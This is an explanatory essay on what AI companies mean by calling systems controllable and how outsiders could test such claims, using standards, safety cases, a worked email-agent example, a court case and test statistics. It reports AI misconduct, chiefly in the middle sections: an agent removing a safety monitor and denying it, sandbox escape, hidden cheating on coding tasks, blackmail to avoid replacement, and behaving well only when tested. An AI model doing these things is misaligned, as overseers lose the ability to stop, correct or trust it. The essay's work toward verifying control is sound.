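# Corporate claims that AI systems are controllable, and how outsiders could verify them

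## What do AI companies promise when they call a system controllable?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) tell customers, investors and governments that people control these systems, or will stay in control as the systems grow more capable. The promise matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A developer trains a frontier model on very large amounts of text and other data, and the finished model can write, program, do mathematics and answer questions in almost any field. Its behaviour comes from this training, whereas programmers set the behaviour of ordinary software line by line. Even the developer has to test the model to find out how it behaves.

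An AI agent is a model with tools that let it search the web, edit files, run programs, send email or spend money. It can take many steps without a person approving each one. Claims about control therefore matter more for agents than for chatbots. Someone still has to act on a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent can carry out its own bad decision, such as deleting a file, before anyone checks it.

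Few companies can afford to build frontier models. The best known are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and Microsoft, which relied for years on OpenAI's models and now also trains its own. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba build them too.

### Control, alignment, containment and oversight

Controllability is the degree to which named people can direct, observe, interrupt and correct an AI system under stated conditions. It matters who these people are because a developer, a paying customer and a government may want to steer the same system in different directions. The conditions matter too, since a technician who can switch off a model in the laboratory may be unable to switch off copies running on other people's machines. A control claim is a company's public statement, in marketing, a policy, a technical report or a legal filing, that its system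 is controllable.

Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues the goals its developers intend. If it doesn't pursue them, people's ability to stop it depends largely on containment and oversight. Containment means technical limits on a system's access to networks, files, credentials (the passwords and keys that open other systems) and the like. Oversight means people or tools watching what the system does, with the power to intervene.

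Suppose a company uses an AI agent to repair its billing software. The agent is aligned if it is trying to repair the software. It is partly contained if it has no credentials for the customer database. An engineer who sees each command and can halt the work provides oversight. Any of these can fail while the others hold. An aligned agent can still do great damage by mistake if it has every password in the company, and a badly aligned agent can do little if it is confined to a locked machine.

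AI companies distinguish between aligning a model and controlling it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, lists model alignment, sandboxing (running a model inside an isolated computing environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate layers of defence. Elsewhere OpenAI writes that powerful systems must be "aligned with human intent, and subject to human control", which suggests it doesn't think either requirement guarantees the other.

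### Microsoft's "subordinate, controllable AI"

The boldest promise came from Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own models. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) announced a team to build superintelligence, by which he means AI that far exceeds human performance at all tasks. He said his version would be "a subordinate, controllable AI, one that won't, that can't open a Pandora's Box". This promises containment ("can't") as well as alignment ("won't"), and containment is a much stronger claim.

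Earlier in the same essay, dated 6 November 2025, he concedes that he does not know how to achieve either. He asks how anyone could contain ("secure and control") a system designed to keep getting smarter than people, let alone align it, which he defines as making it "care" enough about humans not to harm them. He says the work would have to go on "constantly, in perpetuity", and every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part. He writes that no one he has met, including developers, safety researchers and policy experts, "has a reassuring answer to this question".

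Suleyman proposes to close the gap with narrow systems. He expects a series of them, each built for one domain and with "real restrictions on autonomy", to pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges" than one unbounded intelligence. His best example is Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which solved 85% of the case challenges that the *New England Journal of Medicine* sets its readers. Doctors, by his account, solve about 20% at most. The limits of such a system are fairly easy to picture, since it can offer a diagnosis and leave the treatment to a clinician.

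The argument fits his other examples less well. The first application he lists is an AI companion for everyone, to help people learn, act, get work done and feel supported, and it is hard to think of a broader purpose. The seven new models Suleyman announced in June 2026, in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, include a flagship reasoning model with strengths in both mathematics and software engineering, and a coding model for agents. Narrowness may well make some of Microsoft's systems easier to control, but it cannot support a promise about all of them.

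Suleyman also hopes in the essay that his approach is common sense and that restricting autonomy will avoid "some of the risks". Yet he describes an AI that will always serve human interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research". Taken literally, that promises the result even if no one finds the answer he has just said is missing. He may have been setting out a vision and overstated it. He asks who should judge whether people are about to lose control, and says that accountability and oversight are welcome, but doesn't say who the judge should be.

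Promising control was also a way for Microsoft to stand out from its competitors. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) noted that the announcement came just after Microsoft renegotiated its deal with OpenAI, and interpreted it as a sign that the company meant to catch up in an expensive race. Fortune (2025) called the "humanist" label a deliberate contrast with rivals such as OpenAI and Meta. A company has reason to advertise a selling point before it has the evidence, though the claim may still be true.

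Microsoft has since become more specific. On 14 September 2026 it published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its in-house models and opened it to public consultation (Microsoft AI, *Humanist AI in practice*, 2026). Bishop's *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026) reports that the code bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. This improves on "controllable" because a tester can try to shut a model down and watch what it does. But the code is mostly about systems that Microsoft has yet to build. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) notes that Microsoft means it to guide development in 2027 and beyond, and Suleyman told Reuters that it was a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

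### What the other developers promise

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its Model Spec, a long public document on how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026. The company wants models to use good judgment where their instructions run out, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". It named five values: faithfulness to human intent (the foundation), minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

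The detailed rules are more informative than the stated values. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the changes from the previous version. OpenAI now instructs GPT to support people's attempts to oversee it, correct it or shut it down, to make its actions legible, and to flag any evidence that it is misaligned or that someone has compromised the oversight. GPT may warn people that they are making a mistake but may not substitute its judgment for theirs. It also may not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step, which is a sensible rule for agents that can hand work to other agents.

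In one change that goes the other way, OpenAI moved the principle that GPT should control and communicate the side effects of its actions from root level, where only the company can alter it, to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, but he relays the view that it may make little practical difference given what users could already do.

By "human control", OpenAI primarily means its own control rather than the user's. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

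OpenAI also concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, set that admission beside OpenAI's disclosure the week before that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and later denied it. The Spec is therefore a target, and publishing it helps outsiders measure how far the models fall short. But a customer who takes it for a description of the product will be wrong in places.

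An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. The statement describes what Anthropic does to the model, but not whether the training worked or whether it holds up in situations unlike the training.

The comparable statements from Google DeepMind and Meta are even less about specific products. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as Mills reported. Both men were giving their views on what should happen in the world, and neither claimed that Gemini or a Meta model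 will stop when a person tells it to.

### Four kinds of control claim

Companies promise very different things in these statements. Some statements are aims for future systems, some describe a product on sale, some are promises about the company's own conduct, and some appear in legal filings.

Aims are the most common promises and the easiest to make. Suleyman's essay states an aim, as does his team's web page, where he calls humanist superintelligence "advanced AI designed to remain controllable". The Model Spec is largely an aim too, given OpenAI's admission about its current models. A company that states an aim commits itself to trying, and risks some embarrassment if it visibly stops. Nobody can refute the claim until the system exists. An aim is more useful when the company specifies the behaviour in advance, as Microsoft did with shutdown, because outsiders then know what to test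 when the model arrives.

When a company says a product already on sale is controllable, it is making a claim about the present, and there is a product to examine. The difficulty is usually what "control" means. In the June 2026 launch, Suleyman told business customers that by tuning one of Microsoft's models they would get their own model, trained on their data and "controlled by you". In context, this means ownership and customisation. The customer's data stays in the customer's environment, and the model adapts to how the customer works. It does not mean that the customer could halt the model mid-task or would notice if it hid something. A few paragraphs later, he adds that AI systems "must remain tools" and that people "must always remain in control". Because this comes at the end of a product launch, readers could easily take it as a description of the products, but "must" expresses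 a requirement and does not establish that the models meet it.

OpenAI's announcement of Control Room comes closer to describing controllability itself. On 9 November 2026, the company's *Safety* news page listed it as "A new way to track and stop AI workloads". Tracking and stopping are forms of observing and interrupting, so a tester could start by checking whose workloads it covers, how quickly it works, and whether it still works if the model is trying to avoid it.

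A promise about conduct covers what the company will or won't do, not how the system will behave. Anthropic's statement about how it trains Claude is one example. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports another, the declaration by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. An outsider with access to the company's records could often check whether it had kept such a promise. But a company can train a model for obedience, as promised, and still end up with a disobedient one. It can also withdraw the promise, as AI companies have done with safety commitments before.

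Companies make control claims least often in legal filings, where false statements have the most serious consequences. A company can have to answer to investors for a materially false statement in a document such as Anthropic's share prospectus, so lawyers tend to describe risks where the marketing department would have described control. A reader who finds a confident sentence about control on a company's website might reasonably check whether it also appears in the company's filings.

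### The argument of November 2026

In late 2026 the leaders of these companies began to argue in public about whether people should stay in control. In early November Altman warned against surrendering decision-making power to advanced AI, according to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*. On 25 November Mills reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

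People who favour handing some decisions to AI cite self-driving cars. Once statistics show that these cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, they argue, insisting on a human driver causes more deaths, and the same would hold for an AI that prevents disasters or cures diseases better than any person. Critics answer that each such step looks reasonable by itself, but that together they lead to a society that no longer decides anything. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has argued for human control of AI in many public remarks.

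The dispute over delegation bears only indirectly on claims of control. A hospital that lets an AI choose drug doses still has a controllable system if its doctors can see what the AI chooses and take the decision back the next day. Anthropic can therefore, without contradiction, train Claude not to undermine oversight while some of its staff favour extensive delegation. Delegation is harder to reconcile with control when nobody can reverse it, perhaps because the people who used to make the decisions have forgotten how.

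### The warnings of 30 November

Five days later, on Monday 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind shifted from discussing whether people should keep control of AI to whether they could, all speaking out within hours of one another. In their 2 December column, VandeHei and Allen interpreted this as the companies acknowledging that, without limits, their own systems could escape human control.

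OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* opens with the belief that AI should leave people in control, and gives this as the reason both to keep building and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a passage that VandeHei and Allen quote, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman distinguish alignment from controllability, warning that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding.

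They proposed that developers agree on limits that can loosen as safety methods improve, and that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before crossing each new threshold. To measure progress, they suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity measures capability, so it can't be used to determine whether a given model will accept correction. OpenAI, however, would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin pointed out that they did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

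Amodei wanted Congress to act. His suggestions included mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, government power to block training or releases, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Anthropic itself would wait 14 days, and that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve its alignment. Suleyman, who a year earlier had promised an AI that "can't" open Pandora's box, also said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

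One can read all this as candour. A company may control the model it sells today and honestly doubt that it could control a far more capable one, just as an engineer can vouch for a bridge but not for one ten times as long. Some of the companies have also accepted competitive setbacks for the sake of caution, and companies that were only posing would find easier ways to do it. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

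Others see inconsistency or suspect self-interest. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) called the proposal of evolving limits a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Landymore thought Altman's alarm belonged in a satirical newspaper, since Altman runs one of the companies setting the pace of AI development. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

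The candid reading is logically sound, but it explains only the statements in which a company claims control of a present product and voices doubt about a future one. It does not explain Suleyman's essay, in which the promise and the doubt concern the same future system. The doubts have also begun to reach present systems. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. Customers and regulators need to know whether a claim is correct as well as sincere, because an honest executive can be mistaken about a model. For most of these claims, the public has so far had little more than the executive's word.

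## What would have to be true for the claim to hold?

An executive's claim that a company's AI is controllable is hard to check partly because it is so vague. "Controllable" could mean that the model follows instructions or that engineers can switch it off, and the company can cite whichever is true, so almost any outcome fits the claim. If a model ignores an instruction, for example, the company can say that an engineer could have switched it off.

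A control claim can turn out to be false once it has seven details in it: which system and version, in what configuration, controlled by whom, able to do what, under which conditions, with what failure rate, and for how long. As a sentence with blanks:

*[These people] can [do this] to [this version of this system], [set up in this way], under [these conditions], failing no more than [this often], until [this date or event].*

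Five verbs can fill the "do this" blank. Directing a system means giving it a task and having it pursue that task. Observing it means seeing what it is doing soon enough to act. Interrupting it means halting it partway through, and correcting it means changing its behavior in a lasting way. Restoring means putting things back as they were before the system acted, which is separate from interrupting because halting a system doesn't undo what it has done. A company may be able to offer some of these without the others. For example, anyone can close a chatbot's window, but that doesn't correct the model.

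### An office agent that has to stop

Suppose an insurance broker uses an AI agent to answer customers' email, and the supplier says that the broker's staff can stop it whenever they like. With the blanks filled in (the figures are only illustrative), the claim might look like this:

| Blank | The supplier's claim |
|---|---|
| Which system and version | The mail agent, release 4.2, running one dated version of its model |
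| In what configuration | Reads and sends from one shared mailbox; cannot create mailbox rules, schedule messages or start other agents |
| Controlled by whom | Any of three duty managers at the broker |
| Able to do what | Interrupt: no email leaves the mailbox more than ten seconds after a manager presses "stop" |
| Under which conditions | At any hour, with up to 200 messages waiting, even if an incoming email tells the agent to carry on or the model itself tries to |
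| With what failure rate | At most one late stop in 1,000 |
| For how long | 90 days, or until the model, tools or permissions change |

The button could work in two ways. It might send the agent a message asking it to stop, which works only if the model complies. Or it might withdraw the agent's permission to use the mail server, which works whether or not the model cooperates. Both buttons would pass an ordinary demonstration. Their results differ only when the model tries to continue, so the supplier's claim has to cover that case and a tester has to create it.

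The tester should also time the shutdown until the last message leaves the server, because a control page may show "stopped" while forty messages are still waiting to go out. The configuration forbids forwarding rules because one set up by the agent would keep sending customers' letters to outsiders after the agent was switched off.

A tester could now prove the supplier wrong. Five late stops in 200 attempts would be far too many for a rate of one in 1,000, though 200 attempts without a late stop would be too few to confirm that rate. If the supplier replaces the model on day 30, the claim lapses even if nothing has gone wrong, because nobody has tried the button on the new model.

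Even if the claim is true, it covers only interrupting the agent, and a manager has to notice a problem first. If the agent sends 30 emails a minute and the manager takes an hour to notice a problem, 1,800 emails will already have gone out, and stopping the agent within ten seconds hardly helps. The supplier would need a second claim, about observing the agent, with its own conditions and failure rate.

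With a narrow promise about email, the customer at least knows what is covered. A company might fairly object that nobody buys a product because of such a promise, and that the customer still has to guess about everything else the agent does, but the customer was already guessing without it. Microsoft's phrase "subordinate, controllable AI" fills in none of the seven blanks.

### How existing standards define control

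*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), an international technical specification, defines controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a controller intervene in how it functions. The controller can be an authorised person or another external agent. To be controllable, the system must be able to show the controller its state, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions so that its state changes.

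The most useful part may be the definition of an "out of control state", in which a system cannot listen for, or cannot execute, feasible control instructions. The causes range from a lost connection to "system defection". A system can be in this state without doing any harm. For example, an agent whose stop button is disconnected is out of control even if it answers letters well. Answering them badly doesn't put an agent in this state if it would still halt on command.

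ISO/IEC also define the "cost of control", which includes its side effects. For example, halting an agent halfway through a bank transfer could leave the money missing from both accounts. Engineers guard against this with atomic operations, which either finish or don't happen at all. However, TS 8200 is guidance, its definition of controllability contains no figures, and it deliberately leaves open who should be in charge. A company that adopts the definition still has to name who is in charge and set the time limit and the failure rate.

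Car makers have had to supply figures for longer. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often drivers are in a situation where it could happen, and how controllable it is. Controllability is the chance that the people involved could react in time to avoid the harm. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), which assesses motors that sit inside a car's wheels, explains that the three ratings together determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent).

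A hazard is in controllability class C1 if at least 99% of drivers could usually avoid harm, in C2 if at least 90% could, and in C3 if fewer could, while C0 is for mere nuisances. To find out, engineers can put ordinary drivers in a car or simulator, trigger the fault without warning and count how many cope. If 20 out of 20 do, the engineers can be 95% confident that at least 85% of drivers would. The standard accepts that as a basic indication for C2, although 85% falls short of 90%. It also acknowledges that a test for 99% might need an impractical number of drivers, so a C1 rating tends to depend on expert judgment.

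Engineers have a reason to overrate drivers' ability to control a hazard, because doing so reduces the safety work required. For a hazard with the worst severity and the most frequent exposure, class C3 leads to level D, but class C1 leads only to level B. AI companies have the same incentive, because a developer that can say people will catch the model's mistakes has an argument for spending less on preventing them.

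The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the requirement in full, as amended to July 2026. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

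Those last words matter because a halt could otherwise leave the money in neither account. But Article 14 sets no time limit for the halt and no acceptable failure rate. The only number it gives is for human review. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric system, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the duty does not apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I.

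### What carries over to general-purpose models

The best idea to borrow is ISO/IEC's description of a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the AI work and one that controls it. This arrangement suits general-purpose models because the controlling system can be ordinary software, which engineers can specify and test line by line. At the broker's office, the controlling system is the program that withdraws permission to send mail. ISO/IEC add that controllability can be important when the underlying technique doesn't allow full explanation or verification, which fairly describes large language models.

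Their requirement that a system show its state is much harder to meet. The drafters recommend that each state be meaningful to the business, last long enough to test, and be visible to qualified people through logs and debugging tools. A lift has states like that, and so does the software around the mail agent, such as waiting, drafting and sending. But the model inside is billions of numbers, and nobody can list its states or say which ones mean it is about to do something the manager would forbid. Staff can watch what the agent writes and which tools it uses, but they can't rely on it to tell them the rest, as OpenAI learned when the agent that had removed a safety monitor later denied it.

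An AI company could follow the car standard by testing with ordinary users instead of its own engineers and publishing the percentage who could control the system. The comparison is limited because a model, unlike a faulty motor, might detect an attempt to stop it and act differently in response. Car engineers can also identify hazards from the way the car works, but an agent that can write and run programs may fail in ways nobody listed.

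Even for cars, *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) lists the need to re-examine controllability among the challenges of shared control between driver and vehicle. The old percentages describe people who are already steering. A duty manager who supervises the mail agent isn't writing the letters and may not have read one closely for weeks, so the manager will probably react more slowly than someone doing the work.

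Article 14 is awkward to apply to a general-purpose model because the duty depends on what a system is for, and such a model has no single purpose. The Act deals with these models in a separate chapter. The same model could be subject to the stop-button duty when an employer uses it to screen job applicants but not when the broker uses it to answer letters. The Act does, however, have the provider build some oversight measures into the system and the deployer put others in place. This division is sensible because the model's developer could not easily install a stop button in the broker's mail server.

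### Why good behaviour is not enough

In nuclear power, railways and offshore oil, an operator often has to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe in a given use. A safety case starts with a claim, which for the mail agent could be the sentence in the table. The argument for that claim would be that email can leave only through the mail server, the server refuses any sender without a valid permission, the button withdraws that permission within ten seconds, and the agent cannot get it back. Each step needs supporting evidence, which here would be the server's settings, timed tests of the button, a list of the accounts that can grant permissions, and the results of trials in which testers told the model to keep sending no matter what.

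Laying the argument out in steps lets a critic challenge them one at a time. Suppose the agent also has a web browser that somebody has left logged in to the office's webmail. All the evidence is still accurate, but the agent now has a second route out, so the argument fails at its first step.

Suppose the supplier offers simpler evidence, a year of records in which the agent never sent an improper email and always stopped when a manager asked. This is some evidence of alignment, at least for the sort of letters a broker gets. But the control claim is about what would happen if the agent tried to continue after being told to stop. The records contain no such case, so they can't show whether the agent would be stopped. Even the successful stops are ambiguous, because either the stop button or the agent's own cooperation could explain them.

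Bad behaviour can be better evidence of control than good behaviour. If the agent started sending improper emails and a manager noticed and halted it in eight seconds, the broker would have evidence that the button works, which the quiet year did not provide. A company that has had a few scares may therefore know more about its safeguards than one with a spotless record.

Rather than wait for a real incident, testers can run a control evaluation, in which they have a model attempt a forbidden action and see whether the safeguards prevent or catch it. If the model isn't capable enough or doesn't make a full effort, the safeguards will look better than they are.

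Writing a safety case doesn't prevent wishful thinking. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case had assumed it was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for 30 years.

### Controlled by whom?

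Anthropic and the US military disagreed about who should control Claude and went to court, whereas everyone in the broker's office agrees about who should hold the stop button.

Anthropic supplied Claude for national-security work on terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told his officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it, and Anthropic refused two days later. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Claude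 removed as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most.

The department's reasons came largely from a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He cited Anthropic's ability to alter Claude's guardrails and its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him wonder whether the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding.

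On 25 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the department by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The ruling relied on a 2018 law that defines supply-chain risk to include the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, noted Anthropic's admission that it encodes restrictions into Claude. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The majority considered Anthropic's motives irrelevant because, in a passage Bot Mutiny quotes, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

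Anthropic replied that it had no back door into the Claude models the military was using and no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the department couldn't keep using an old version indefinitely. Both can be right because, in the template's terms, the company denied that it could interrupt Claude, while the judges said that it could still direct Claude.

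The department also had only partial control. It could stop using Claude (it allowed itself up to six months to do so), but it could not make Claude perform tasks that Anthropic had trained it to refuse. When Claude refused a government user's request, Anthropic's control worked at the expense of the user's. Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

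The ruling is weak evidence that Anthropic has effective control over Claude. The law required only a risk, and a developer can have enough influence over a model to disrupt an operation without having enough to guarantee that the model behaves well. The judges also left much of the assessment to the government. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the competing risks.

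Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the department may choose its contractors, but argues that Congress wrote this law against "intentional sabotage by hostile, anti-American actors". In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also thinks Congress had other threats in mind. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" to cover only deceptive and subversive acts, and Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. The company also argued that Hegseth should have considered milder remedies, including operational controls. The majority accepted that he could choose a clean break over a detailed inquiry into every use of Claude.

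Henderson's distinction is useful outside the law. If a developer declares a restriction, a customer can write it into the configuration and test what the model refuses. If the restriction is secret, the customer may discover it at the worst moment. But the majority had a point about new versions, because a declaration about this year's Claude doesn't bind next year's. An insurance broker has a similar problem if its supplier can update the mail agent overnight, so the broker's claim should name who can change the agent as well as who can stop it.

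In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the administration had retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would.

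### How much control do developers have now?

The Pentagon feared that a developer had too much control over its model, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks developers have far too little. MIRI is a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Its short memo *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* bases its argument on present systems.

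MIRI argues that developers can only patch faults by trial and error because a model's behaviour comes from its training. For example, Elon Musk's company xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok later called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. Musk said he had tried without success to fix the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's words, and complained that the problem was in the underlying model.

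The memo's other examples include "jailbreaks", which are requests worded so that a model drops its developer's restrictions. Users have found them for every model so far. When a user caught Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on programming tasks, it apologised, then cheated again where it was harder to spot. In a deliberately artificial experiment, models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaks when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. OpenAI's o1 model was given a hacking exercise in which the target computer had failed to start. It broke into the program running the exercise and got the answer from there.

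Much of this is strong evidence, but it concerns some kinds of control more than others. Developers and users struggled to direct and correct Grok and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The blackmail experiment concerns alignment, and o1 got past its containment. None of these examples involves a system that kept running after someone tried to stop it, and nothing in the memo suggests that xAI could not have switched Grok off. Many of the examples also come from models of 2024 and 2025, although OpenAI's more recent trouble with the removed monitor suggests that newer models still have the problem.

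The reply to MIRI is that people can have limited, well-specified control over something they don't understand. A farmer can fence in a bull without knowing what it will do next. If the stop button works by cutting off the mail server, the broker's claim can be true even if the model lies, cheats on programming tasks and gives in to every jailbreak. Testers can check the server's settings and measure how quickly the button works without understanding what goes on inside the model.

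However, the reply only justifies claims about behavior that the fence constrains. It doesn't show that the agent's letters to customers are truthful, which customers may care about more than the button. The reply also gets harder to defend as the agent becomes more useful, because every new tool is another possible way around the fence that somebody has to anticipate and block.

MIRI's last point is that some models recognise when they are being tested and behave well in order to pass. This invalidates a test of a button that relies on the model's consent. It is less of a problem when the button works through the mail server, but testers still need the model to make a real effort when it plays the attacker. They also have to think of the escape routes before a capable model does. The people who built the hacking exercise given to o1 accidentally left one open, and o1 found it.

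## What can a company's own tests show?

Most of the published evidence about control comes from the developers. They can test a model before anyone else has it, with its safeguards on or off, as many times as their budgets allow. They report the results in system cards released with each new model and in longer risk reports. The results that sound best are those in which the model never did the forbidden thing over many runs, but how much they prove depends first of all on how many runs there were.

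### What a clean record proves

If a model fails in a fraction *p* of its runs, the chance of one clean run is 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who has just seen *n* clean runs can ask how high *p* could be before such a streak became hard to believe. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

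*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate the runs leave room for | Failures a day at a million sessions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 |

A company can't tell from 3,000 clean runs whether its model never fails or fails nearly 1,000 times a day. The test of the broker's mail agent was also too small. The supplier promised at most one late stop in 1,000, but 200 good stops are consistent with a rate of one in 67. Backing up the promise would take about 3,000 good stops.

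Three million runs are practical if each is a short question to a chatbot, but an agent's task can take much longer. At an hour each, 3 million runs would take about 340 years, or 125 days with a thousand copies running at once. By then the model may be out of date. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, on 9 June, and had upgraded the model twice by 9 November.

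If one of the *n* runs fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, so a company that wants to claim a rate below 0.1% needs about 4,700 runs instead of 3,000. If the company then fixes the fault, it has to restart the count from zero, strictly speaking, because the earlier runs tested the system as it was before the fix.

### Where the sum stops working

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, all test the same system, and resemble real use. AI companies have trouble meeting each of these assumptions.

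A company that runs one billing task a thousand times, changing only the customer's name, learns little more than it would from one run, because whatever makes the model behave well the first time will probably do so again. Testers can also vary the task, the tools and the tone of the instructions, but only in ways they think of.

It can also be hard to say what counts as "the same system". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two products are one underlying model. Fable is open to anyone and has strong extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that when Fable's filters block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. A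 Fable customer may therefore receive answers from three different models.

The filters change as well. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. That may be right, and the drop may only reflect fewer false alarms, but a clean record from the old filters isn't evidence about the new ones. Customers also change the system whenever they connect a new tool. Tests of an agent that could only read files show very little about how it will behave once it can send email.

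In practice, engineers carry over some confidence from one version to the next, and they should, but the formula can't be used to calculate how much.

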